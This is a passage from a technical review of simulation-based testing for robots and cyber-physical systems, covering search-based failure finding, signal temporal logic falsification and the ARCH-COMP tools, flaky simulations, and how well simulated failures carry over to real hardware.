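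The score combines navigation and walking, because a run can fail when Ant falls over as well as when it hits a wall. An engineer would have to sort the failures by cause before attributing any to the planner.

### Indoor navigation software

Two recent studies tested robots in more realistic buildings. *RoboVAST* (Pasch, Wiest and colleagues, 2026) tested Nav2, an open-source navigation system, on a simulated TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot. It varied the route, obstacles, sensor noise and one software setting systematically, rather than by guided search, across five indoor maps. This produced 5,480 configurations, and running each one 20 times took about seven hours on a cluster with up to 1,920 processors.

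The repetitions helped them separate systematic failures from occasional ones:

| What the tests checked | Runs that passed | Failed runs from configurations that failed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Safe distance from obstacles | 61.2% | 94% |
| Localisation with degraded sensors | 82.8% | 33% |
| Staying close to the planned path | 98.1% | 35% |

Most of the safety failures depended on the layout, so a single run would usually have revealed them. With degraded sensors, most failures came from configurations that sometimes passed, so a single run could easily have missed them.

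The safety oracle set a strict minimum distance between the centres of the robot and the obstacle. This was the sum of the robot's radius, a stopping distance of 5 cm and the distance from the obstacle's centre to its corner. The rule in effect treated a cube 80 cm wide as a circle through its corners. A robot that passed the middle of a flat side with 20 cm to spare would therefore fail, so the 39% failure rate probably includes some harmless runs.

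Failures clustered at corners, in doorways and near walls, and were rare in open areas and straight hallways. Pasch and colleagues note that many successful routes crossed areas with few failures, so heavy traffic alone doesn't explain the clusters. This gives testers a good reason to start a search from a doorway or a corner. The pattern also fits the ANYmal results, where the L-shaped corridor was the hardest layout for both algorithms.

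Wu and colleagues tested the latest mobile robot from the Spanish manufacturer PAL Robotics with simulated people moving around it. Their tool gives a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, a labelled map of the building and a requirement that the robot should be made to violate, such as keeping a safe distance from people. The model describes a realistic scene, such as workers sorting packages, then assigns each person a task and a path along numbered points on the map. After each simulation, the tool sends the model the smallest distance between the robot and a person and prompts it for a more dangerous version.

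This is also a search loop, in which the model replaces random mutation. The numbered points limit how precisely the model can place people. The generated scenes made the robot's behaviour vary more than a baseline method did. A robot can behave differently from run to run and still meet every requirement, so this variation is only a clue that something may be wrong.

### Robot arms

Search can also test robots that stay in one place. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (Humeniuk, Reid and colleagues, 2024) tests two simulated arms that move cardboard boxes from a conveyor belt to a pallet. One lifts the boxes by suction, and the other grips them between two fingers. A neural network finds the boxes in a camera image, and its output determines where the arm reaches.

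Each test uses ten numbers to set the position and rotation of three boxes and the brightness of the light. The fitness function measures the network's largest errors in locating the boxes and estimating their angles. A separate oracle fails the test if, for example, the arm puts a box down more than 5 degrees out of line. The team ran a genetic algorithm and random search five times each, with 220 tests per run.

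| Arm | Random search, failed tests | Genetic algorithm, failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Suction | 532 of 1,093 (49%) | 794 of 1,082 (73%) |
| Two-finger gripper | 27 of 1,100 (2.5%) | 34 of 1,084 (3.1%) |

The genetic algorithm clearly helped with the suction arm. With the gripper, it found seven more failures, a reported improvement of 26%, but chance could easily produce that difference.

Both networks had scored 0.98 out of 1 on a standard detection measure using simulated images, yet the suction arm failed in about half of the random tests. Part of the reason may be that the tests rotated boxes by up to 30 degrees, while the training images rotated them by at most 25. The detection measure also doesn't show whether an error is small enough for the arm to complete its task.

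The choice of fitness function affected which faults the search found. On the suction arm, random search found 22 failures that occurred even though the network had located the boxes accurately, while the genetic algorithm found 12. The genetic algorithm's fitness function rewarded vision errors, so it did not guide the search towards problems with the arm.

The team retrained the networks on images from the failed and nearly failed tests, then ran those tests again. All but four of about 1,600 passed. The networks had seen these scenes in training, so this result doesn't show how well they would do on new ones. Better vision did not fix the remaining failures. Sometimes the arm shook before putting a box down, and sometimes the boxes were too close together for the gripper's fingers.

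Robot arms can also have physical limits that make most random tests invalid. In keyhole surgery, for example, a tool must pivot around the point where it enters the body. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) compares several ways to encode tests for robots with this constraint. One uses two angles for the tool's direction and a third number for its depth, so changing any of them still produces a movement around the pivot. The genetic search with this encoding starts from knowledge from earlier exploratory runs, so a fair comparison with random search would have to count those runs too.

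### Rerunning a suite on new software

Regression testing was the only use for Surrealist that all eight ANYbotics engineers chose. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (Jiang, Sun and Zheng, 2025) defines it as rerunning tests after a change to check that existing functions still work. (ROS is a widely used software framework for robots.) In ordinary software, engineers can often rerun only the tests that involve the changed code. In a robot, a small change to perception can alter what the planner does and then how the robot moves, so it is harder to tell which tests are safe to skip.

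The survey doesn't explain the engineers' choice, but judging by how the company worked, one reason may be that they could run a whole stored suite in parallel. A search has to wait for some results before it can choose the next test. ANYbotics generated one suite and used it to compare five versions of its software. Its engineers rated this approach 4.6 out of 5 relative to their earlier manual methods.

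Rerunning a suite takes four steps:

1. Load each stored test.
2. Run the new software on it in the same simulator, preferably several times.
3. Record the outcome, the smallest clearance and the time taken.
4. Compare the old and new results test by test.

The last step matters because an update can introduce new faults even when the total number of passed tests rises. Suppose the old version passes 60 of 100 tests and the new one passes 70. The new version may pass 25 tests that the old one failed but fail 15 that it passed, and the engineers need to look at those 15 before they release the update.

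Some of the changes may be due to chance. If a robot passes a certain test 80% of the time, two runs of it will have different results 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, even with identical software. With 100 such tests, about 32 would appear to have changed. This is why Humeniuk, Reid and colleagues reran each remaining failure five times, and why ANYbotics engineers asked for confidence intervals on the success rates.

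A stored suite also becomes less useful as developers fix the failures in it. The software may end up handling those particular layouts well and similar ones badly. Developers can avoid this by keeping the old tests and generating new ones against each new version. In the ANYmal pilot, algorithm B never made a safety stop on the offset boxes in the suite generated against algorithm A, but it made one in 8.3% of the offset-box tests in the suite generated against B.

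## Testing controllers in other cyber-physical systems

The requirements for a satellite's attitude controller or an engine's fuel controller concern quantities that change over time, such as a speed, a pressure or an angle. These controllers have no obstacles to avoid, so testers can't score them by distance to an obstacle. Instead, control engineers write the requirements as formulas and use falsification to find an input that violates one.

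### Turning a requirement into a score

The usual language for these formulas is signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004. A signal is any quantity that varies over time. "The speed must stay below 120 km/h for the first 20 seconds" becomes:

G[0,20] (speed < 120)

G ("globally") means that a condition holds throughout the time window, which is given in brackets in seconds. F ("eventually") means that the condition holds at least once in the window.

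Robustness is the signed margin by which a run meets a formula. A positive value means that the run met the requirement, and a negative value means that it broke it. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) credits the idea to Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas, who published it in 2006. A program computes the margin from the formula with a few rules:

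| Formula | Margin |
|---|---|
| speed < 120 at one moment | 120 − speed |
| always A | smallest margin of A in the time window |
| eventually A | largest margin of A in the time window |
| A and B | smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | larger of the two margins |
| not A | margin of A with its sign reversed |

If the speed peaks at 117 km/h, the margin, which is the smallest value of 120 − speed, is 3. If it peaks at 124 km/h, the margin is −4 and the run is a counterexample. The search tries to push the margin below zero, using it as a score in the way other searches use a distance, but nobody has to design this score by hand.

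The rules also work for nested formulas. One benchmark has five cars driving in a line. At every moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap between the last two cars must reach 15 at some point in the next 30 seconds. For each starting moment, the program takes the largest gap in the following 30 seconds and subtracts 15. The margin is the smallest of these results, so a single 30-second stretch in which the gap peaks at 12 makes the margin −3 or lower.

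In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) describe each test of a car's automatic transmission with ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake. These are settings at evenly spaced times over 50 seconds, joined by a smooth curve. The speed must stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. With full throttle at every setting and no braking, it reaches 120.2, a margin of −0.2. With full throttle at only the first three settings and none afterwards, it peaks at 119.6 in that period, a margin of 0.4. The fourth setting applies at 25 seconds, but the throttle starts falling towards it at about 17 seconds, early enough to prevent the violation.

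### When one margin hides another

Suppose a car must keep its speed below 120 km/h and its engine below 4,750 revolutions per minute (rpm). In one test, the margins are 3 km/h and 200 rpm. The rule for "and" keeps the smaller number, so the score is 3. If another test reduces the engine margin to 20 rpm and leaves the speed margin unchanged, the score is still 3. The engine is now within 0.5% of its limit, but the search can't detect this progress from the score. This scale problem arises because the rule compares km/h with rpm as if they were the same unit.

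When two conditions are joined by "or", the score is the larger of their margins, so the smaller one has no effect. This matters in practice because, according to *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019), most industrial requirements say that a trigger must lead to a response, which is logically equivalent to "no trigger, or a response". For example, one transmission requirement is that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the vehicle speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds. If the engine peaks at 4,000 rpm and the vehicle speed at 30, the margins are 1,000 and 5, and the score is 1,000. Raising the vehicle speed to 34 doesn't change the score unless the engine's peak has already dropped to about 3,000 rpm.

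The simplest remedy is to divide each margin by the range of its signal. If the vehicle speed can vary by 200 km/h and the engine speed by 6,000 rpm, margins of 3 km/h and 20 rpm become 0.015 and about 0.003, so the search now targets the engine-speed requirement. However, *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) warns that one requirement can still mask another after scaling. For example, if the system always comes close to breaking one requirement but never does, that requirement's small margin hides progress on the others.

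Other remedies keep a separate margin for each part of the requirement. Both the 2019 and 2022 papers use multi-armed bandit algorithms, which divide a limited number of tries among several options, here the parts of the requirement, according to how well each has done so far. The tool ForeSee uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose one part at a time, then improves the input by numerical search. It computes a numerical margin for the chosen part and checks only whether the run meets the others.

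### S-TaLiRo, Breach and the ARCH competition

S-TaLiRo and Breach are long-established toolboxes for falsification. Both work with models built in Simulink, a widely used program in which engineers draw a controller as connected blocks. In S-TaLiRo, the tester supplies the model and the formula. For each input, the tester also specifies a range, the number of settings and a type of curve. The tool then runs the usual search loop, using the margin as the score. It offers several search methods, including simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse test to escape a dead end. Breach, which Alexandre Donzé presented in 2010, also simulates models and computes margins. ForeSee builds on Breach.

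Developers of falsification tools have compared them every year since 2017 in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, which had eight tools. The benchmarks include the transmission, an engine's fuel control, a magnet held in position by a neural network, the five cars, an F-16's ground-collision avoidance, a steam condenser and a pacemaker. Each tool had ten runs per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per run.

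The table compares random sampling with three of the tools when all inputs had to follow a fixed format. CRLFal, which trains a reinforcement-learning agent, used at most 100 simulations. GLLMPro prompts OpenAI's GPT-5 for new inputs, giving it the formula, the signal names and the margins so far. Each cell gives the number of successful runs out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those runs.

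| Requirement | Random | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (30.7) | 8 (472.6) | 10 (1.0) |
| Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 (18.8) | 10 (20.7) | 7 (52.4) | 10 (1.0) |
| No quick shift out of first gear | 10 (20.5) | 10 (40.7) | 10 (34.0) | 10 (36.4) |
| If engine below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed below 50 for 8 s | 10 (472.2) | 10 (53.3) | 10 (252.4) | 9 (316.7) |
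| Five cars, linked gaps (CC5) | 10 (37.4) | 10 (4.5) | 10 (52.2) | 7 (250.9) |

Khandait and colleagues did not name a winner because no tool was best in every case. Random sampling beat all three tools on the first-gear requirement, and it beat two of the three on the engine limit and on CC5.

No tool entered in 2026 found a violation of the requirement that the condenser's pressure stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. FReaK, which did not enter that year, had found one in all ten runs in 2025, after 45 simulations on average. It learns an approximately linear model of the system, which lets an exact solver look for the path with the smallest margin. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports 2024 results in which FReaK failed on the F-16 and on one fuel-control requirement, while a tool using decision trees succeeded on both. In 2026, every tool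 that reported a result for SB2, a requirement from a set of artificial benchmarks, also failed to find a violation.

Part-X estimates the share of inputs that break a requirement, which would be useful when a search finds no violations. Its 2026 estimates are hard to trust. For a requirement about second gear, it put the upper limit on this share at zero, even though it had found violations in all ten runs. Random sampling needed about 74 simulations to find a violation, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs break the requirement.

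**Language models.** Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested a similar tool, LLM-Falsifier, on 21 of the 2025 competition's requirements, with free choice of input format. Using the small model GPT-5 mini and at most 100 simulations per run, it found violations of 17 requirements at least once. It matched or beat the best competition tool on 14 requirements, and found violations of six on the first simulation in every run.

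The transmission example explains some of this success. Even full throttle exceeds the speed limit by only 0.2, so the violations occupy a tiny part of the search space, which random sampling missed in 1,500 tries. A language model given the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed" searches that part first, as an engineer would. Without the names and the formula in the prompt, a smaller model needed 25 simulations on average, compared with 1.4 with them. Names helped much less with the gear requirements. A gear is a whole number, so the margin stays the same over many different inputs. With GPT-5 mini, LLM-Falsifier never found a violation of two of the four gear requirements.

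Names can't explain the first-try success on a stricter requirement for the magnet, one of six such successes. The version without names also broke this requirement on the first simulation every time, while random sampling never did. The first guess may have been at the edge of the permitted range, or the range may have been wrong. Nejati and colleagues report that ARIsTEO, a competing tool, broke the same requirement on its first simulation in all 50 runs in 2021 because its team had mistakenly used the wider range from a related requirement.

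GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds to produce a suggestion on the transmission benchmark, so the method makes sense mainly when simulations are slow. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, and newer models may improve these results.

**Errors in formulas.** Nejati and colleagues found other false successes in ARIsTEO's early results. In 2020, the team swapped two cars in one formula. It then required the car behind to be ahead, so the first simulation always violated it. In another formula, they typed a time window of 1 to 18 seconds instead of 1 to 37. A formula makes a requirement unambiguous, but an engineer can still write the wrong formula. Since 2021, the organisers have rerun the inputs that teams submit if their checking software supports the model.

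### A supercharger controller

In some industrial studies, researchers wrote the scores by hand instead of deriving them from formulas. For *MiL Testing of Highly Configurable Continuous Controllers*, Matinnejad, Nejati and colleagues (2014) worked with the car-parts supplier Delphi on a supercharger controller. A supercharger blows extra air into an engine, and the controller regulates the air pressure by moving a flap to a requested position. The Simulink model of the controller and flap has 443 blocks.

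Each test requests one flap position and then another. The team scored each test on how far the flap strays from the requested position after it should have settled, how far it overshoots, and how long it takes to respond. In earlier work they had varied only the two positions, but here they also varied six calibration values, which engineers adjust to suit the hardware, so each test consisted of eight numbers.

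The method has four steps:

1. Change one number at a time at various points in the search space, and measure how much the score changes. For stability, only four of the eight numbers had much effect.
2. Run tests spread widely across the numbers that matter.
3. Build a regression tree, which divides the tests into groups with similar scores, and choose the worst group.
4. Search that group with hill climbing, using a surrogate model to skip simulations that are unlikely to improve the score.

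In an example with 1,000 tests, the worst group for stability was the 182 tests with a low final position and a high value for one of the calibration numbers. Their average score was 0.0135, compared with 0.0078 overall.

The surrogate made the search eight times faster for one requirement and let it find worse violations of another, but did not help with the third. The method found serious violations that both manual testing and the team's earlier two-number search had missed. In a companion article, Matinnejad and Nejati report that search also produced better tests than domain experts did. When the team ran the generated tests with the controller on real hardware, they found differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

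### A satellite that takes 84 minutes to simulate

*Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) presented ARIsTEO for testing models that are too slow to search directly. The main case was a satellite model from the company LuxSpace with 2,192 blocks, which takes about 84 minutes to simulate 24 hours in orbit. The inputs are the temperatures of four components, each described by 16 settings, so a test has 64 numbers. The satellite's orientation must stay within 2 degrees of its target all day, so the margin is 2 degrees minus the largest error.

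ARIsTEO runs the real model once and fits an equation to the recorded inputs and outputs. One day of satellite data gives about 2.8 million time steps. In the competition, ARIsTEO uses an equation of this form:

y(t) = a₁y(t − 1) + a₂y(t − 2) + b₁u(t − 2) + b₂u(t − 3)

Here u is the input, y is the output, and the fitting procedure chooses the four constants. Each new output depends on the last two outputs and on two slightly older inputs. The equation takes far less time to run than the satellite model, so S-TaLiRo can search it thoroughly. When S-TaLiRo finds a violation, ARIsTEO runs that input on the satellite model. If the violation also occurs there, the search ends. Otherwise, ARIsTEO adds the new data, refits the equation and searches again.

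The team tried three versions of the orientation requirement, each with a wide and a narrow range of temperatures. ARIsTEO found a violation in all six combinations in the first round, in about four hours each. Run by itself for four hours, S-TaLiRo found none on the two stricter versions, but each of its simulations took about 2.3 hours, so it had time for fewer than two. The comparison shows that ARIsTEO can find a violation with about two simulations of the real model, but not how long S-TaLiRo would have needed.

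The team estimated that a full statistical comparison on the satellite model would take 50 years of computing, so they used five small models instead. On average, ARIsTEO found a violation in about 48% of runs and S-TaLiRo in 24%, with the whole difference coming from three of the five models.

In the 2026 competition, with free choice of input format, ARIsTEO never found a violation of three transmission requirements, although random sampling violated each of them in every run, after 59 to 251 simulations on average. ARIsTEO simulates only the inputs its equation picks out, so if the equation misrepresents how the gearbox behaves, ARIsTEO may keep simulating inputs that don't violate the requirements.

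### From signals to road scenes

These methods carry over only partly to vehicles that steer by camera. Any ten throttle and brake settings within their limits make a valid test of a gearbox, but to test a camera-steered car, testers have to change the scene and let the simulator draw the images. ARIsTEO's equation can't replace this step because it relates a few input signals to a few outputs and can't represent a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

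The formulas still work when a few numbers describe the scene and the requirement concerns something the simulator measures. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) applies the same falsification method to ARCH benchmarks and to a car's lane-keeping system, using tests based on the 2023 road-generation contest. Lane keeping suits the method because the car's distance from the lane centre is already a signal.

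Many driving requirements refer to things that no signal records. "Give way to a pedestrian who is about to cross" depends on what the pedestrian intends. A tester could replace this with "a pedestrian within 1 m of the kerb, facing the road", but a car would then violate the formula by driving past someone waiting for a bus, and the formula would not cover a child running towards the road from 3 m away. Traffic laws about red lights or speed limits, which LawBreaker formalises, are easier to express because they refer to events that a simulator can record.

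## Checking that a failure found in simulation is real

A search produces a list of failed simulation runs. Before engineers try to fix a failure, they need to know whether it recurs when the run is repeated, whether the system under test caused it, and whether it would also happen on the physical machine.

### Does the failure recur?

*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated junction where a car driven by Apollo has to get round a stationary vehicle while another car waits at a red light. In 4 of 20 runs of the same test, Apollo's car turned left from a lane for straight-ahead traffic, cut in front of the waiting car and hit it. In the other 16, it stopped well behind that car. Across 6,158 scenarios from eight test generators, the team found 187 in which a collision happened in some runs but not in others.

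That is only about 3%, but the share can be far higher. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran each random test ten times on five combinations of simulator and driving system. They used 1,000 tests per combination, but only 100 for TransFuser because it was so slow. The table shows the percentage of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others.

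| Simulator and driver | Staying in lane | Distance to vehicles | Distance to static objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, TransFuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, with traffic | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, road only | 1% | – | – | – |

The last two rows use the same simulator and the same driver. The road-only tests come from the lane-keeping contest, and the other tests add vehicles, static objects, weather and time of day. A simulator can therefore give consistent verdicts on simple tests but very inconsistent ones on complex tests, so a tester has to measure flakiness on the kind of test the search will produce.

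In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) found that 40 of 128 CARLA scenarios (31%) gave different numbers of violations over ten runs. They had fixed the random seeds of the driving system, TransFuser++, so they attribute the variation to the simulator. In one scenario, the car met another at a four-way stop. Depending on the run, it crossed safely, hit the other car, got stuck facing it, or got stuck and then pushed through, colliding several times.

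The team suggests several reasons why repeated runs of the same scenario can differ. The simulator's physics, sensors and traffic control run in parallel, so they can finish in a different order each time. Adding decimal numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the result, and a tiny difference in position can later change which car goes first. Some programs also schedule tasks by the computer's clock instead of simulated time. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, reproduced all 200 of its scenarios exactly, but it had no pedestrians or cyclists and used a different driving system, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

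The system under test can add randomness too. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) studies an industrial lift controller that uses a genetic algorithm to assign lifts, and a robot arm whose neural network turns random noise into movements. Both can behave differently on each run, even if the simulator is repeatable.

**How many reruns.** If a test fails with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep that chance below 5%, a tester needs:

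n > ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| The test fails | Runs needed | Chance that all of them pass |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 5 | 3.1% |
| A fifth of the time | 14 | 4.4% |
| One time in 20 | 59 | 4.8% |
| One time in 100 | 299 | 5.0% |

At five minutes per run, 14 runs take 70 minutes and 299 take about 25 hours. Both flakiness studies ran each test ten times. A test that fails a fifth of the time has about an 11% chance of passing all ten runs, so both studies probably undercounted flaky tests.

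The failure rate should be estimated from the reruns alone. The search selected the original run because it failed, so including it would make the failure look more frequent than it is. A few reruns give only a rough estimate. For example, 4 failures in 20 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

A flaky failure, which appears in only some runs of the same test, can still be real. A car that hits someone in a fifth of runs has a serious fault, and real traffic varies more than a simulator does. Testers should therefore record how often the test fails rather than discard it because it sometimes passes.

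Random variation also misleads the search itself. Suppose a drone always passes the boxes in layout A at 1.6 m. The search also tries 100 other layouts, in which the clearance averages 2.5 m, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m between flights. With one flight each, the lowest of those 100 results will be around 1.25 m. The search then ranks that layout as more dangerous than A, although its next flight will probably leave about 2.5 m. If the algorithm stores 1.25 m as the layout's score, it may also reject neighbouring layouts that are more dangerous, because their measured clearances are above 1.25 m.

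Amini and colleagues measured how much the number of draws matters. They ran random testing with one simulation per test and again with ten, keeping the worst result of the ten. Over 1,000 BeamNG tests with traffic, the number that failed the lane-keeping requirement rose from 240 to 669. With Pylot, failures on distance to other vehicles rose from 19 to 66. The second version used ten times as many simulations and had no better way of choosing tests, so two studies that count failures under different rerun rules can't be compared. (The figures for CARLA's built-in driver are harder to accept. On distance to vehicles they rise from 0 to 645, although only 7% of such tests changed their verdict in the team's first experiment.)

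The simplest protection is to rerun a test before the search keeps it as the new best or uses it as a parent, and to score it by the median of its runs. Surrealist instead scores each layout by the worst of its ten flights. Using the worst flight suits a tester who wants to know whether a crash can happen at all, provided every layout gets the same number of flights.

Rerunning every test takes a lot of computing time, so Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test's score would vary. On three of the set-ups, the classifiers reached F1-scores (which combine precision and recall) of 82% to 96%. A search can use these predictions to rerun only the tests whose scores are likely to vary.

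Delta debugging makes a failure easier to reproduce by removing parts of the test and checking whether the failure remains. A test covering a full day of lift traffic, with thousands of passengers, may shrink to the few arrivals just before the fault. The usual method runs each shortened version once, which doesn't work if the outcome varies between runs. Valle and colleagues instead ran tests up to 30 times, grouped similar failures, and accepted a cut only if it preserved the original kind of failure at a similar rate.

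In all six lift scenarios, the shortened tests reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. For LeoRover, a wheeled robot, the median reproduction rate was 100% on two circuits and above 80% on the third. The team attributes this to shorter runs having fewer random events before the failure that could change the outcome.

Huai and colleagues replayed only Apollo's planning module. The planner gives the same output for the same input, but in a full simulation its inputs arrive at slightly different moments in each run. Their tool records the messages between modules, works out which ones the planner used for each decision, and feeds them back to it. This reproduced the faulty decisions behind 658 collisions every time and cut the time needed to reproduce failures by 44% to 78%. Engineers can use the replay to check a repair to the planner, but it doesn't show how often the car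 would receive those inputs.

### Did the system cause it?

Some failures come from the simulator. In the flakiest CARLA scenario that Osikowicz and colleagues found, a software bug let the car drive through a street barrier. The car did this in every run, but the simulator recorded anywhere from zero to five collisions. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 flaky tests to see how common such faults were. Only one test showed something physically impossible: the street disappeared from under the car. In 11 others, vehicles became unstable, for example by spinning on the spot, and the remaining 28 showed ordinary variations in driving. Discarding every flaky test as a simulator error would therefore discard mostly believable failures.

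**Collisions that no driver could avoid.** A car can also crash in a valid, realistic simulation without having made a mistake. Suppose it is driving at 25 m/s when another car cuts in at 15 m/s. If the driver or software takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², the gap it needs is:

10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 8) = 11.25 m

The 10 is the difference in speed between the two cars. If the other car cuts in 12 m ahead, good software can only just avoid a crash by braking, and at 8 m braking can't prevent one. A search that minimizes distance will tend to move the cut-in closer than 12 m, until the crash is certain.

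Actors that drive into the car cause a similar problem. If a lorry hits a car waiting at a red light, the distance falls to zero and the test gets the best possible score. Testers could exclude every crash in which another vehicle hits the car from behind, but they would then miss crashes caused by the car braking hard for no reason.

One remedy is to run the same test on a second driving system. Kang and colleagues did this and counted a failure only if the second system passed, which shows that the crash was avoidable. If both systems crash, the test may be impossible to pass or both systems may be poor.

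**Building the hardest manageable test.** Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, calculate in advance which situations a vehicle can handle. Their method, critical configuration testing or CCTest, needs three measurements of the vehicle:

- the distance it needs to stop from a given speed
- the time it takes to cover a given distance while accelerating
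- the speed it has reached by the end of that distance.

At a junction with a main road, the car can either stop before the crossing area or get across before anyone arrives. Suppose the car is 20 m from a crossing area that is 10 m long, and is driving at 10 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s². Stopping takes 10 m, so waiting is safe. Driving the 30 m to the far side takes about 2.4 seconds and brings the car to 14.8 m/s. A vehicle on the main road travelling at the speed limit of 15 m/s covers 36 m in that time. Crossing is therefore safe only if that vehicle is more than 36 m away and the car has at least 22 m of free road beyond the junction in which to stop.

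If the car is instead 8 m from the junction, it can't stop in time. Crossing takes about 1.6 seconds, during which the other vehicle travels 23 m. If that vehicle is 20 m away, neither stopping nor crossing is safe, so CCTest leaves the arrangement out. If it is 25 m away and the road beyond the junction is clear enough, the car can just get across, so a crash is the autopilot's fault.

CCTest makes the test as hard as these limits allow. The vehicle on the main road always drives at the speed limit, and the vehicle beyond the junction is always stationary. An autopilot that could handle those conditions could in principle also handle a slower vehicle at the same distance.

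All four end-to-end systems in the study (InterFuser, MILE, TransFuser and LMDrive) had accidents and broke traffic rules in such tests, and some left the road or their route. Li and colleagues also ran these systems on the Carla Leaderboard, a standard driving benchmark, and found that its scores don't distinguish avoidable accidents from unavoidable ones.

The earlier CCTest study, *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), shows why the boundary between waiting and going is a good place to test. In one set of lane changes, CARLA's built-in autopilot waited safely when one of the distances between the vehicles was below about 13 m and changed lanes safely when it was above about 20 m. It had an accident in most of the tests between those distances.

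The guarantee holds only where the three measurements are valid. If engineers measure braking on a dry road, a test in the rain may still be impossible to pass. The method also covers only a few kinds of conflict, such as those at junctions, merges and traffic lights, with at most two other vehicles. It does not cover pedestrians who change direction.

*Dynasto* (2026) checks whether failures are valid as it searches for them. It first uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary to make the system fail, and records the adversary's actions. A genetic algorithm then varies the vehicles' starting positions, headings, speeds and lanes while the adversary repeats those actions. A test scores higher if its failure passes a set of validity rules. The rules matter because the recorded adversary no longer reacts, so from a new starting position it may simply drive into the car being tested.

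Every such method needs a point in time from which to assess whether the crash was avoidable. If a child steps out 10 m ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, the car can't stop. But a careful driver might have slowed down earlier because parked vans were hiding the pavement. The crash was avoidable ten seconds earlier, but a test that starts with the child already in the road would classify it as unavoidable, even if the system drives too fast past parked vans.

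### Does it happen on the machine?

According to Birchler and colleagues, simulators poorly reproduce the force and play in motors and gears, the noise and delay in sensors, and the reflections and textures in camera images. Any of these inaccuracies can cause a failure in simulation that wouldn't happen on the real robot, or hide one that would.

Few studies measure both errors. Khizra Sohail and colleagues (October 2026) measured both for LeoRover in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*. The robot follows a track marked with coloured tape, and a neural network converts each camera image into a forward speed and a turning speed.

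The team searched for small patterns of noise that make the robot leave the track. A pattern has up to ten circular patches, each with a radius of 3 to 10 pixels, and covers less than 10% of the image. The search had two objectives, to change the network's steering as much as possible and to alter as few pixels as possible. It scored each pattern on 51 images representing different driving situations, so that the pattern would work in more than one place. It placed patches mainly in the parts of the image that most influence the steering.

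The search used only the network's output. The team then ran each pattern twice in the Gazebo simulator to check whether the robot left the track. The table shows the median share of patterns that made the robot leave the track, over 30 searches per method.

| Method | Patterns that caused a failure |
|---|---|
| Unguided | 53.85% |
| Evolutionary search, one image at a time | 50.0% |
| Evolutionary search, all 51 images | 57.5% |
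| The same, guided to influential parts of the image | 70.0% |

The unguided baseline lacks both the archive and the guidance. Evolutionary search on all 51 images has the archive but no guidance, so it separates the two effects. It was not significantly better than the baseline, while adding guidance raised the rate by 12.5 points. The guided method took about 1.6 hours per search, compared with one hour for the baseline.

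For the physical trials, the team chose 60 of the 600 patterns from the guided method. Half had made the simulated robot fail, after short, medium or long times. The other half had not, and ranged from small patterns to large ones. Each pattern got one run on the real robot. Comparing that run with both simulated runs gives 120 pairs:

| | Real robot failed | Real robot stayed on track |
|---|---|---|
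| Simulation failed | 58 | 3 |
| Simulation passed | 28 | 31 |

Of the 61 simulated failures, 58 also happened on the robot, a precision of 0.95. The simulation predicted 58 of the 86 physical failures, a recall of 0.67, so it missed about a third of them.

That third depends on the team's choice to take half of the patterns from each group. The share of simulation passes that corresponded to a failure on the robot, 28 of 59 (47%), depends less on that choice. With the same error rates, recall would be about 0.82 if 70% of patterns had failed in simulation, as in a typical search, but about 0.18 if only 10% had. For a well-tested system that rarely fails in simulation, the simulation could therefore miss most physical failures.

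Some of the misses may have causes other than an unrealistic simulator. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns. The team uses this difference to explain why the real robot left the track sooner, but a tighter track could also cause failures that an oval doesn't. The two environments also used different rules for deciding when the robot had left the track. The team ran each pattern only once on the real robot, so nobody knows how many of the physical results would recur.

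The high precision is still useful because engineers can trust most of the failures they find this way. The match was weaker for SaFUZZ, where four of six drone faults recurred on the real aircraft.

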